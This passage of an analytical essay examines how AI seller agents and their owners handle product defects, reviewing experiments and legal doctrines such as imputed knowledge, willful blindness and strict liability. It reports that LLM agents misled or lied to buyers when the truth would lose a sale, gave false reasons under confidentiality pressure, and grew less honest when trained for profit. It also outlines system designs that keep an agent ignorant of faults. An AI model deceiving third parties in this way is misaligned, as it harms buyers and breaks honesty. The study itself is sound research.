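The manager loses 150 points if a launch fails, and so has a reason to inspect first. In the simple car market, by contrast, the buyer bears the loss from a fault that nobody found. The launch is more like the sale of the repairable car, where the owner has a reason to inspect even under a duty to disclose. Models that inspect to avoid their own losses might not inspect when someone else would bear the loss.

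Severity might even have the opposite effect in a sale. If the fault reduced the car's value to $1,000 instead of $4,000, buyers would pay $7,300 for an average car. An owner who put the chance of a fault at 60% would then gain $3,200 by not inspecting, up from $2,300. A seller agent that responded to these incentives would be least willing to look for the faults that reduce a car's value most. But an agent that responded as little to probability as these models did would not be much more likely to skip the inspection when it suspected a fault, so buyers would have less reason to treat an uninspected car as a bad sign.

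Tafveez's prompts also make the option to inspect hard to overlook. They describe the evidence, its cost and the chance of a problem, and ask for a decision, whereas an agent listing a car for its owner would have to notice for itself that nobody had checked the gearbox. The scenarios also concern safety in fields such as healthcare, where a model may be more careful than it would be with a used car. The inspection rates are therefore a poor guide to how often seller agents would inspect what they sell, and may well be too high.

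The experiments described below show what AI agents do with bad news they already have. None of them lets an AI seller choose whether to test its product. The results still matter for strategic ignorance, because an owner whose agent will hide a known fault has less need to keep the agent from learning about it.

### Agents that know about the defect

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, gave six models a product record that listed true features, marketing claims and known defects. A scripted buyer then asked five factual questions, and a program classified each answer as accurate, misleading or false by comparing it with the record. The researchers used 15 products, some good and some defective, and varied both the reward for a sale and the instructions, which ranged from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission.

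The quality of the product had the largest effect on how often the answers were misleading or false, more than three times the effect of the instructions. The agents mostly misled buyers when the truth would have lost them the sale. Offering a bigger reward in the prompt changed almost nothing. All six models complied when told not to manipulate. Even with permission to manipulate, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misleading or false answers only about 19% of the time, and GPT-5.5's behavior hardly changed with anything the researchers varied.

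These results are fairly encouraging for buyers who ask the right questions. They don't show whether an agent would mention a defect the buyer hadn't thought to ask about, which is the omission a duty to disclose is meant to prevent.

Zaman and colleagues also tested the models on five other tasks, including a debate and a bargaining game. They ranked the models by how manipulative they were in each of the first five tasks they designed. The rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in the sales task. Six models are too few to measure such correlations well. Still, a model that inspects carefully before a launch, or bargains honestly over a bag of rice, might behave differently when selling a faulty car.

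A used-car test in *The Point of No Return* (2026) comes closer to an ordinary sale. The seller model has a list of the material defects in a 2016 Ford pickup with an asking price of $18,500. The buyer, also a model, asks about one issue at a time, such as whether the transmission slips. The seller must choose whether to disclose or conceal the issue, then write a reply. A seller that conceals often doesn't lie outright. It may instead mention only part of the problem, play it down or offer vague reassurance, and an experiment that counted only false statements would miss such replies.

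An agent can also refuse to answer. In a sample conversation from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a buyer asks an agent selling a Civic for the lowest price the seller would accept. The agent replies that it can't share the seller's minimum and offers to pass on a bid. The agent omits information without deceiving the buyer, who knows what is being withheld. This works well for a minimum price because every seller has one. But if an agent refused to discuss the gearbox, the buyer would assume it was faulty. An agent trying to protect the price therefore has to hide that it is withholding anything, which can lead it to lie.

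In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated an office in which agents acting for four employees had to divide up some work. Two agents learned from private messages that their employees refused to work with a colleague because he had harassed them. The agents were instructed in their system prompt not to reveal what their employees had shared privately, but another agent kept asking for reasons. Of 140 agents running on openly available models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from the colleague. Of these, 107 either gave a false reason or offered a true consideration as if it were the real reason, although nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

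Stricter confidentiality instructions were better at keeping the preference secret. With no instruction, 71% of agents disclosed it, compared with 29% under a moderate instruction and 1% under a strict one. A harassed employee has a much better claim to privacy than the owner of a faulty car, so agents might be less willing to deceive on the owner's behalf. But a seller agent told to keep a fault secret faces a similar conflict each time a buyer asks about it, and not knowing about the fault would remove that conflict.

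Training can make agents better at withholding information. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do a task for someone without revealing facts that the other side could exploit, such as a tenant's budget. During training, another model tried to infer the private facts from each reply, and the agent lost reward for whatever that model recovered. This reduced leakage in single exchanges by 31 to 44 percentage points. Huang and colleagues set limits on what an agent should withhold, including limits based on truthfulness and on legal and safety obligations. But the training itself uses a list of facts to protect, and a seller could add the gearbox to that list.

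### Bargaining over a hidden price

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had AI agents bargain over cheap goods such as rice, soap and canned tuna. Each agent had a reservation price, the worst price it would accept. In some versions, one agent knew the other's reservation price, while the other knew only the range that the first agent's price came from. The agents exchanged messages and offers for up to six rounds. In one conversation, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price.

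Another model, GPT-5.2, rated the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lying, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information without lying. When only one side was informed, the averages for the five models tested were between 1.01 and 1.26. So the agents typically did more than withhold information, but usually didn't lie outright.

Their efforts didn't get them a better deal. When only the seller knew both prices, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the gains from trade so that the buyer got 70% and the seller 29%, with the rest lost when they failed to agree. When only the buyer knew both prices, the seller got 68%. All five models showed the same pattern, although bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will do better. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the uninformed side made ambitious opening offers, and the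 informed side moved towards them.

The apparent advantage of ignorance may not hold for other models or other kinds of bargaining. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer with private information about demand and a seller without it. When both sides used the same model, the informed buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models.

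More importantly, the hidden fact in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment is a reservation price, not a defect. A bag of rice is just as good whether the seller would have taken $1.29 or $1.95 for it. Buyers don't expect sellers to announce their lowest price, and keeping it private doesn't mislead them about the goods. The ignorant agents also knew everything about the goods. They didn't know the other side's reservation price, and they couldn't choose whether to find out. We can therefore learn very little from the result about a seller who avoids an inspection.

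The effect of training seems more relevant. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible in these negotiations. When they trained it as a seller, the price moved in its favor by 35% to 47% of the total gains available, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. In one case, the average price was more than the goods were worth to the buyer. When they trained the model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, which reduced the combined gains by up to 14% of the available total.

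The reward depended only on profit, yet the model became less honest. Training for profit could in principle also teach an agent to skip inspections if skipping them earned more, but this experiment didn't test this because the agents had nothing to inspect.

### Markets with hidden quality

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied lying about quality in a simulated online market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. In each round, sellers decided whether to make high-quality or low-quality goods and which quality to advertise. High-quality goods cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and were worth $12 to a buyer. Low-quality goods cost $2 to make, sold for $3 and were worth $4. Buyers saw the true quality only after they had paid, and could then give the seller a good or bad rating.

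In half of the comparison, ratings were the buyers' only protection. In the other half, sellers could also attach a staked guarantee, a sum of money they lost if a claim proved false. The stake was $8 for a claim of high quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and received the stake if the challenge succeeded.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, advertised honestly | $4 | $4 |
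| Low quality, advertised honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $6 | −$4 |
| Low quality, advertised as high, with a guarantee that the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a false guarantee with probability p, a seller who cheats earns 6 − 8p dollars on average. This is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale whenever p is above 1/4. Challenging also makes sense for the buyer, who can win $8 by spending $1.

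With ratings alone, sellers misrepresented 45.8 of the 357.0 items they sold in an average run, or about 13%. With guarantees available, they misrepresented 14.0 out of 461.6, or 3%. The sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and the buyers' total gain nearly doubled, from $776 to $1,485.

Profit incentives can't fully explain these figures. Buyers had more than enough money and bought everything that sellers listed, so a seller who cared only about profit would have cheated on every sale when there were only ratings. When guarantees were available, the same seller would have kept cheating and left the guarantee off, since goods without one sold just as well. GPT-4o did neither, so some of the improvement must have come from how the model responded to the rules. A more ruthless agent might have discovered that it could still cheat by not offering a guarantee. Buyers could prevent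 this by refusing to buy unguaranteed goods advertised as high quality.

Lei and colleagues then allowed sellers to send each other messages and used the messages to spread bad news about higher platform fees, debts or a price war. Guarantees kept misrepresented sales to zero under the fees and to 1.0 per run under the debts, compared with 7.4 to 9.8 in the markets that had only ratings. Guarantees made little difference in the price war (8.0 compared with 9.8). Oddly, sellers under pressure cheated far less than sellers in the calmer market with only ratings, who cheated 45.8 times per run, so the messages may have had an effect of their own. Each version had only five runs and their results varied a lot, so the general direction is more trustworthy than any single number.

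In an earlier experiment, reported in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) recruited 250 people as buyers for about 5,000 rounds of sales. The AI sellers deceived the buyers, but staked claims limited the deception. Lei and colleagues add that guarantees in that experiment raised honest sellers' profits.

Sellers in TruthMarketTwin choose the quality of their products, so they always know it. Both the reduction in cheating and the cheating that remained therefore involve lies. What happens to the stake depends on whether the claim is true, not on what the seller knew, so a similar guarantee could also affect sellers who never checked their products.

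### Experts who diagnose and sell

A mechanic who both diagnoses a fault and sells the repair can cheat in other ways. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such markets, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing four customers and four experts who diagnose and treat their problems. Each customer has a big or a small problem but can't tell which. An expensive treatment solves either one, while a cheap treatment solves only the small one.

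With no rules and only one round, experts with no stated goal always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Customers stayed away and the market collapsed. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and customers came in, but the experts kept cheating. Letting customers recognize experts they had dealt with before made the experts with no stated goal somewhat more honest, but they still cheated most of the time. Requiring experts to charge for the treatment they actually gave did little to make them honest.

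Two changes did help. A rule that made experts solve every customer's problem brought all the customers into the market, even though experts still overcharged when they could. Telling the experts to care about fairness, or about the combined payoff of expert and customer, mostly eliminated fraud, though some unnecessary expensive treatments remained. An owner's instructions can therefore strongly affect an agent's honesty, but few owners would tell their agent to care as much about the buyer's money as about their own.

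The instructions also described the task neutrally, as a game between Player A and Player B, and told the models to find a strategy. A model might cheat more readily in such a game than when dealing with a real customer.

Every expert received a free and perfectly accurate diagnosis before choosing a treatment. The experiment therefore measures how experts use a diagnosis, but it can't show whether they would avoid making one. A real mechanic could save time by not inspecting a car closely, then recommend the cheap repair in good faith.

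### A sales agent on real websites

Evidence from real sales is scarcer. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) reports a trial of Javo, a sales agent built by training an openly available model on 4.6 million conversations between buyers and sellers. The trial ran on 100 websites between May and September 2026. It randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to a second agent based on GPT-5.2, to no agent or, on some sites, to human sales staff.

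Human auditors found unsupported claims about products or policies in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of the GPT-5.2 agent's. Customers returned 4.0% of orders in the Javo group and 4.1% in the group with no agent. Complaints were rare in both groups, at 0.18 per 1,000 visitors with Javo and 0.20 with no agent.

These rates are far lower than the rates of deception in the simulated markets, but the agents had far fewer chances to lie. Both worked from the shop's own catalog, and a filter checked prices, discounts and statements about policy before customers saw them. Javo's training also included 34,000 examples that taught it to respect limits, such as not making claims that weren't in the catalog. A version trained without those examples did slightly better on a sales benchmark (7.13 out of 10, against 7.01). But on a test that requires agents to follow a shop's policies, it completed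 58% of tasks, compared with 73% for the full version and 65% for the model before any sales training. This fits the bargaining experiment, in which training for profit alone made agents less honest, and it suggests that developers can prevent some of the damage from training agents to sell.

The trial warrants caution because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and the study had no independent statistical review. Some of its sales figures are also surprising. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent, and 16.9% higher with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent, which implies that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue by about 6%, even though only 8% of visitors ever wrote to it.

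Even if all its figures are right, the audit doesn't show whether the agents left out defects, because it measured only false and unsupported claims. The agents also had no way of inspecting the goods. If a shop has never tested a sofa's legs, or has chosen to leave complaints about them out of its catalog, the agent could praise the sofa using only claims that the catalog supports. Returns would reveal only the defects that customers noticed in time to send the sofa back.

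## How a seller agent could be kept ignorant, and who is held to know

Whoever sets up a seller agent decides which defects it can mention, and can leave one out of its records without telling the agent to lie.

Suppose a dealer uses such an agent to sell the faulty car. The firm is ignorant if nobody who works there has found the fault and no record of it exists. The agent can be ignorant even when the firm isn't, because it has only a language model, its instructions, the records and tools it can use, and anything it has stored from earlier conversations, and the fault may not appear in any of these. The model learned from text written before the car came up for sale, so it can't have learned that this gearbox slips, though it may have learned that gearboxes of this type often do.

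*Operational Agency* (2026), a proposal for tracing blame when AI systems do harm, compares training a model to doing research. It concludes that the law should treat the developer as knowing the risks that the training data reflects. A developer would then find it hard to claim that a common gearbox failure was unforeseeable, though a dealer who only rents the model has a better excuse for not foreseeing it.

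### Designs that keep the fault from the agent

The simplest way for a firm to keep its selling agent ignorant is not to connect it to the workshop's repair records or to customers' complaints. The firm can also leave the agent unable to order an inspection, so that it can't check a suspicion. It can have one agent inspect the cars and another sell them, and pass only a price and a description from the first to the second. If the selling agent does hear of a fault, perhaps from someone who took the car for a test drive, the firm can wipe its memory before the next buyer arrives. Rewarding the agent only for sales doesn't hide any information, but it gives the agent no reason to look for faults.

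| Design | Ordinary reason for it | Evidence that it exists |
|---|---|---|
| No access to repair or complaint records | Customers' privacy, and the cost of joining old systems | Partly documented: the sales agents in Tannenbaum's trial worked from the shop's catalog |
| No way to order an inspection | An agent could run up large bills at $500 a time | Documented: the same agents could not inspect the goods |
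| Separate agents for inspecting and selling | Keeps the wish for a sale from influencing the inspection | Familiar among human staff, only a possibility for AI sellers |
| No memory between conversations | Privacy and lower running costs | Ordinary: a language model keeps nothing unless a developer adds storage. Wiping memory to lose a defect is only a possibility |
| Reward for sales alone | Sales are easy to count | Documented in the laboratory, where Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a model for profit |

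None of this evidence shows a firm choosing a design to keep its agent ignorant, and firms often have good, innocent reasons for limiting what an agent can see. Chopra and White argue in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?* that software can breach a person's privacy even if no human ever sees the data, and that whether it does depends on what the software is able and empowered to do. A dealer may well want to keep a seller agent away from files containing customers' addresses and unpaid bills.

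But a slipping gearbox is a fact about a car, and the firm could pass it on without the customer's name. If it passes on nothing, privacy doesn't explain the design. Another test is whether the design also keeps out good news. If the agent can quote every clean inspection report but can't reach the failed ones, the cost of connecting the firm's systems doesn't explain the gap.

### One car and two computer systems

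In March, the car's previous owner brings it to the dealer's workshop. A mechanic finds the fault, enters it in the repair system and quotes $2,000 to fix it. The owner declines and trades in the car in April. The sales department gives its agent the mileage, some photographs and a price. When a buyer asks about the gearbox, the agent searches everything it has access to and replies, "We have no record of any problem." The buyer pays $8,200.

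The firm has received $4,200 more than the car is worth. If the fault had come to light, the firm could have sold the car as faulty for $4,000, or repaired it, sold it for $10,000 and kept $8,000. Because its two systems aren't connected, the firm earns $200 more than it would have by repairing the car. The buyer loses $4,200, and nobody makes the repair, which would have added $4,000 more in value than it cost.

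*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists information asymmetry among the problems that agents create. The usual worry is that an agent knows something its principal doesn't. In this firm, the principal knows more than the agent and profits from the agent's ignorance.

It is hard to call the reply a lie, because it matched all the information the agent could access. But the buyer heard "we" and took the reply as a statement about the firm, and that statement was false. If the agent had said it couldn't see the workshop's records, the buyer would have known what to ask next.

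The buyer loses $4,200 either way, but whether this is deception also depends on why the records were separate. If a manager cut the connection so that the agent would give this answer, the manager used the agent to deceive the buyer. If an engineer never got round to connecting the systems, the buyer was misled by accident.

Training an agent to be honest doesn't prevent this. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe the usual standard of honesty for language models as giving accurate information without misleading the user. They criticize computer scientists for concentrating on the agent and its user and neglecting the third parties the agent deals with. The car's buyer is a third party. An agent can also meet the standard by reporting its records accurately, even if someone else has removed the important one.

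### Does honesty include a duty to find out?

One view is that honesty concerns only what a person knows. Finding out more is a matter of care, which costs money. An owner who has driven a car for two years without trouble and sells it without a $500 inspection has not been dishonest. A duty to investigate would also have no obvious limit, because a more thorough inspection is always possible. Buyers who pay the average price for a car that nobody has examined lose nothing on average.

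That last point fails if the owner privately suspects a fault. Cars whose owners correctly put the chance of a fault at 60% are worth $6,400 on average, so an owner who sells one for $8,200 overcharges the buyer by an average of $1,800. The average overcharge is $4,200 if the owner knows about the fault and zero if the owner has no particular suspicion. By this measure, selling despite a strong suspicion does a little over two-fifths of the harm of concealing a known fault.

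One argument for a duty to find out is that a buyer who hears "no known problems" assumes somebody has made a reasonable effort to know, and a seller who has arranged not to look takes advantage of that assumption. Another is that the dealer could find the repair record in seconds, while the buyer would have to spend $500 to learn the same thing. A third is that if ignorance always excused people, anyone planning to do something wrong could arrange their excuse in advance.

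Ignorance is culpable when a person is to blame for it, but people disagree about how much of that blame carries over to what the person does next. Suppose two managers both leave the repair records unconnected to the seller agent. One would have disclosed the fault if she had seen it, while the other left the records unconnected because he knew he would be tempted to hide what they contained. The second seems worse, though the sales look identical from outside. A human salesperson would also have to avoid the records again for each car, with a chance to reconsider each time, whereas a manager using a seller agent makes one decision that covers every later sale.

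Honesty seems to require a seller to check the records it already has and not to imply that it has looked further than it has. A duty to buy new information is harder to derive from honesty alone. The strongest argument for such a duty applies to owners who already suspect a problem, and the law makes a similar distinction.

### What an agent knows, its principal knows

Many disclosure duties, such as the American lead-paint rule, cover only defects the seller knows about. Under such a rule, the dealer in the example has no duty to tell the buyer about the gearbox unless the law treats the dealer as knowing about it.

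The law usually treats a seller as knowing what its human agent knows. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) explains the doctrine of imputed knowledge, under which a principal is charged with facts that its agent knows and that are material to the agent's duties. In one example, an agent sells a collector's painting as a Vermeer, knowing that it is a forgery. The buyer can sue both the agent and the collector for fraud, even though the collector didn't know about the forgery.

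Imputation applies even if the agent never passed the fact on, and even if the principal had told the agent not to. Buyers therefore don't have to prove a private understanding between agent and principal, which they could rarely do. DeMott argues that without imputation, principals could deal with outsiders on the basis of "heads I win, tails you lose". They would keep the profit if the buyer never found out, and blame the agent if the buyer did. She adds that imputation discourages organizations from confining bad facts to staff who take no part in the sale. The mechanic is one of those staff, so the firm has to count as knowing what he found.

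Disclaimers may not protect the firm much. In a California Supreme Court case, the contract warned the buyer that the seller's agent, Yakel, had no authority to make representations about the house. Yakel knew the house was defective and had it repainted, which hid the damage. The court noted that such a clause limits claims about what an agent said but doesn't exempt the seller from liability for the seller's own conduct. A dealer who posts a notice that its AI assistant can't vouch for any car might still be liable for its own conduct.

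DeMott describes several limits on imputation that would matter for AI:

- Courts don't charge a principal with what an agent learned under a duty of confidentiality to somebody else. A dealer might use this to argue that repair records belong to the workshop's customers.
- They don't charge a principal with facts that the agent has forgotten. Some courts presume that an agent remembers anything learned recently, which DeMott prefers because forgetting bad facts can be convenient. A firm that wipes its agent's memory every night has a weaker claim to this exception than a person whose memory failed.
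- American courts mostly ignore where the agent learned a fact, but an English court in 1884 refused to charge a company with something its secretary had heard at a relative's funeral. A language model acquires most of its knowledge before any seller puts it to work, so this difference could decide a case.

### When two innocent parties add up to a false statement

Under the doctrine of imputation, a principal is treated as knowing what its agent knows. According to DeMott, courts generally don't impute a principal's knowledge to its agent, so the seller agent doesn't count as knowing what the mechanic knows. That is a problem for a buyer who sues for fraud, which requires a statement that somebody knew was false.

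The English case of *Armstrong v Strain*, decided in 1951 and upheld on appeal, closely resembles the car example. According to isurv's summary, the owner of a bungalow in Southend had underpinned it five times because the clay beneath it kept shrinking. He had it redecorated and put it up for sale without telling his estate agents about the underpinning. One of them told the buyer that any building society would lend £1,200 on it, and honestly believed this.

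The buyers lost because the owner, who knew about the underpinning, didn't know what the agents were saying, and the agents didn't know that what they said was untrue. Neither was dishonest, and the court would not combine their states of mind to find dishonesty. The judge, Devlin, distinguished a fact that a person has "pigeon-holed" somewhere in the brain from one the person is fully conscious of, and held that deceit requires the second kind of knowledge. A fault recorded in the dealer's repair system is like a pigeon-holed fact. If courts reasoned about the car in the same way, the buyer would lose a claim for deceit unless somebody who knew about the fault also knew what the agent was telling buyers.

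The result changes if the seller keeps the agent ignorant on purpose, as English judges said in 1840 in a similar case. DeMott reports that American courts can hold a principal liable for withholding a fact knowing that the agent will misstate it. She compares this to showing the buyer a printed catalog that the seller knows is wrong. The buyer may also have claims, such as breach of warranty, that don't depend on anyone knowing the statement was false.

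In a large firm, the relevant facts may be scattered among many people. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis (2019) uses an example to distinguish information from knowledge. Someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to say whether they have five dollars, but doesn't know until they add the amounts and get $4.94. In criminal cases, most American federal appeals courts require prosecutors to find one employee who knew everything needed for a conviction. Under the alternative, the collective knowledge doctrine from a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, courts add up what all employees know.

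Diamantis thinks the first rule encourages firms to spread information thinly, while the second pushes them into wasteful monitoring. He wants courts to ask how much effort the firm would need to turn the information into knowledge, and whether similar firms do so. Looking up a car's repair history before selling it takes little effort. But if no dealers connected their seller agents to repair records, the comparison with other dealers would count in this dealer's favor.

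### Having reason to know, and refusing to look

The law can also treat people as knowing things they never learned. In DeMott's example, Dora, an agent selling a house, notices small piles of sawdust around the foundations. She knows that sawdust suggests termites but doesn't check, because she doesn't want to delay the sale. Dora has reason to know about the termites, and the law treats the owner as having reason to know too. DeMott explains that if only actual knowledge counted, agents would be tempted to avoid finding out about defects.

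Suppose instead that Dora never visits the house. She might still be at fault, but only if she or the owner had a duty to inspect it. Constructive knowledge, which the law bases on what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed, therefore has little effect on sellers who have seen no warning signs and have no duty to inspect.

Warning signs might include a photograph of the car with oil under the gearbox, or the model's background knowledge. DeMott's Dora lives in a neighborhood where high winds damage buildings, and this alone gives her reason to know that the house she is selling is at risk. An agent whose model has learned from thousands of complaints about a type of gearbox is in a similar position, if courts treat software as they would treat Dora.

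Willful blindness is more serious, and Diamantis explains that courts treat it as equivalent to knowledge because they consider it equally culpable. The leading American test comes from the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB*. As Perrier (2025) summarizes it in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, the fact must be highly probable and the defendant must have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The defendant must also have believed that the fact was highly probable. In *Global-Tech*, a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The court counted this silence against the company, so keeping one's own agent ignorant can be evidence of willful blindness.

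A manager who hears the mechanic's warning about this car and then blocks the agent's access to its file would probably meet the test. A manager who blocks access to all the files, knowing only that three in ten of these cars have the fault, is a less clear case. Any one car is probably sound, but the chance that at least one car in ten is faulty is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The manager can therefore be almost certain that the design will hide faults from some buyers without strongly suspecting any particular car. A test applied to one fact at a time could miss this, the most likely way for a firm to use such a design.

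### Proposals for deciding what AI systems and their owners know

The law attributes knowledge to a company through the people who work for it. Diamantis points out in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* that algorithms are not employees and have no mental states that the law could attribute to a company. If somebody returns from a test drive and messages the seller agent that the gearbox slips, and no human reads the message, the firm may be able to say that it doesn't know about the problem. It would know if a salesman had received the message. Diamantis worries that this rewards companies for automating too soon.

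Chopra and White (2005), in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, ask when an artificial agent knows something and when its principal should count as knowing it too. Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, sets out the test from Chopra and White's later book. Under this test, an artificial agent knows a fact if the fact is true and the agent has ready access to it, can use it to do its job, and acquired it by a reliable process. Amazon's website knows a customer's address because it can easily look the address up and send books there. It wouldn't know an address that it could recover only through an impractically long computation.

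By this test, the seller agent knows about the test driver's message, assuming it stored the message properly. It doesn't know about the mechanic's entry, because it has no access to the repair system. The test describes the agent accurately, but a firm could control whether the agent counts as knowing by choosing which systems to connect it to.

Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, argues that the law must sometimes treat companies as knowing what is on their servers. He draws on the philosophical idea that a mind can include outside aids to thought, such as a calculator or a card index. Where the law does so, the dealer would be treated as knowing about both the message and the mechanic's entry, regardless of what the seller agent could access.

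He also proposes that when companies use algorithms in employees' roles, the law treat them as having the same mental states as companies that behave the same way through employees. This would deal with the unread message, but it would leave in place the gaps that already exist in the law about people. A human salesman who knew nothing of the repair record would be as innocent as the estate agents in *Armstrong v Strain*, so the buyer of the car would still have trouble proving deceit.

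Perrier tries to measure a company's knowledge. Each way of finding a fact gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1/(1 + T/τ) × (1 − ε)

Here T is the time or cost of finding the fact, τ is a reference time that suits the context, and ε is the chance that the answer is wrong. The company's score is the highest that any available method achieves. Perrier would treat the company as having constructive knowledge if this score passes a threshold, and actual knowledge if the company has run a search that meets a high standard of reliability. Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding a reliable search that would take little effort, despite a high probability that the fact is true. Perrier's hypothetical examples include moving incriminating documents to a data store that company-wide searches skip.

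Errors at each stage combine. If retrieval fails 2% of the time, and summarizing and checking the result each go wrong 1% of the time, the overall error rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 4%. If τ is ten minutes and a connected agent could find the mechanic's entry in five seconds with this error rate, the score is about 0.95. If the systems aren't connected and someone has to spend 40 minutes getting the answer from the workshop, the score falls to about 0.19.

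So the design that keeps the agent ignorant also makes the firm look less knowledgeable. Whether Perrier's measure can correct for this depends on what counts as an available method. In one of his examples, a bank has constructive knowledge of fraud because it could have built a better detection system but didn't. If a connection that the dealer could easily have built counts in the same way, the score returns to 0.95. The score also depends on the reference time, τ. With τ set to eight hours, the slow inquiry alone scores about 0.89. Perrier suggests no values for the thresholds, so a court would have to set the most important numbers itself.

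| | Mechanic recorded the fault, agent can't reach the record | Only the seller agent received the warning | Nobody has inspected the car or seen signs of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, as DeMott describes it for people | Firm knows, through the mechanic | Doubtful, since the agent isn't a person | Firm doesn't know |
| Chopra's test | Seller agent doesn't know | Seller agent knows | Seller agent doesn't know |
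| Diamantis on the extended corporate mind | Firm can count as knowing | Firm can count as knowing | Firm doesn't know |
| Perrier's measure | Depends on which searches count as available | Firm probably knows | No record to find |

The approaches look for knowledge in different places, but the last column shows the same result for all of them. They can stop a firm from denying knowledge of information it already has, but they don't treat an owner who skips the $500 inspection as knowing about the fault.

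### What logs can prove

Perrier expects logs of searches, retrieved documents and instructions to become the main evidence of what a company knew. The logs could expose deliberate blindness by showing, for example, that a filter blocked the seller agent's request for the car's repair history, or that a manager removed the connection the day after the mechanic made his entry. They could also clear an honest dealer by showing that there was nothing to find.

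Proof of ignorance also affects prices. In the earlier market, where a quarter of owners were uninformed by chance and silence was legal, buyers paid about $6,210 for a car without a report because they couldn't tell who was hiding a fault. If complete and trustworthy logs let uninformed owners prove they knew nothing, those owners would get $8,200. Buyers would pay only $4,000 to an owner who showed neither a report nor a log, so owners would gain nothing by hiding a known fault.

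But owners can also choose whether to inspect their cars. As in the earlier case where owners could prove their ignorance, owners with such logs would have no reason to inspect a car that couldn't be repaired.

A log can show that a firm knew nothing only if it covers everyone and every system in the firm. The seller agent's log would accurately show that the agent searched everything it could reach and found no fault. A dealer whose workshop had recorded the fault could produce the same log as a dealer who had never looked, so a careful buyer in the same market would still pay only $6,210. A buyer who took the log as proof that the firm knew nothing would pay $8,200 for a car worth $4,000.

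## Rules and designs that make ignorance unprofitable

A buyer who is certain to get $6,000 back if the car turns out to be faulty doesn't need to work out what the dealer knew or which records the dealer's agent could search. The payment depends on the car's condition, so the dealer can't avoid it by staying ignorant. Lawmakers and online marketplaces could also require tests, record them or let outsiders run them. These remedies should remove the gain from not looking, but even one that does may lead sellers to use a test that finds very little, or make them pay for inspections that cost more than they are worth.

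### Paying for the fault, whatever the seller knew

If the seller owes the buyer $6,000 whenever the car has the fault, buyers will pay $10,000 for any car, because they end up with either a sound car or a faulty one plus $6,000. An owner who never inspects expects to pay back 0.3 × $6,000 = $1,800 and nets $8,200. An owner who knows about the fault and hides it keeps $4,000, the same as if they had disclosed it. Across sound and faulty cars, informed owners also average $8,200 before the inspection fee, so learning about the fault no longer lowers what an owner can expect to earn before that fee.

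When a repair is possible, an owner does better by inspecting, because inspecting and fixing any fault nets $8,900, the same as under a duty to disclose. When no repair is possible, an inspection would only cost the owner $500, so owners don't inspect. That is also the right result, because nobody could have used the information.

The market where an inspection cost $1,500 was the harder case. A quarter of owners put the chance of a fault at 60%, and the rest put it at 20%. Under a duty to disclose, neither group inspected if buyers paid $8,200 for an uninspected car.

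| What the owner nets, with a $1,500 fee | Confident owner (20%) | Worried owner (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't inspect, duty to disclose | $8,200 | $8,200 |
| Doesn't inspect, owes $6,000 for a fault | $8,800 | $6,400 |
| Inspects and repairs, under either rule | $8,100 | $7,300 |

With the $6,000 payment, worried owners inspect and confident owners don't, and no court has to find out what either suspected. An inspection leads on average to $2,400 of improvement in a worried owner's car but only $800 in a confident owner's, so the $1,500 is spent only where the average improvement is worth more than that.

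Owners also lose their reason to prefer lax tests. A certificate can't raise the price when buyers already have full protection, so the owner tests only to find faults and fix them. A full test saves the owner 0.3 × ($6,000 − $2,000) = $1,200 on average, and a test that misses half of the faults saves $600. The owner will therefore pay up to $600 more for the full test, which is the value of the additional repairs.

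### Negligence and strict liability

Lawyers call a rule like this strict liability, because the seller pays however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, the seller pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Polinsky and Shavell found that strict liability completely changes the disclosure problem, while negligence leaves it unchanged.

In their model of negligence, a firm spends x per unit on care in making its product, which lowers the probability of harm, r(x). It chooses x before it can learn how serious the harm would be, so it relies on the average harm, E(h). The best level of care, x*, minimizes x + r(x) × E(h), and courts use x* as the legal standard. A firm below the standard must pay for the harm as well as its care, which costs more than meeting the standard, so every firm meets it and none is ever liable. Buyers bear all the harm, and sellers gain as much from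 ignorance as they would with no liability. The standard covers only how the firm makes the product, so a firm can meet it without ever testing the product.

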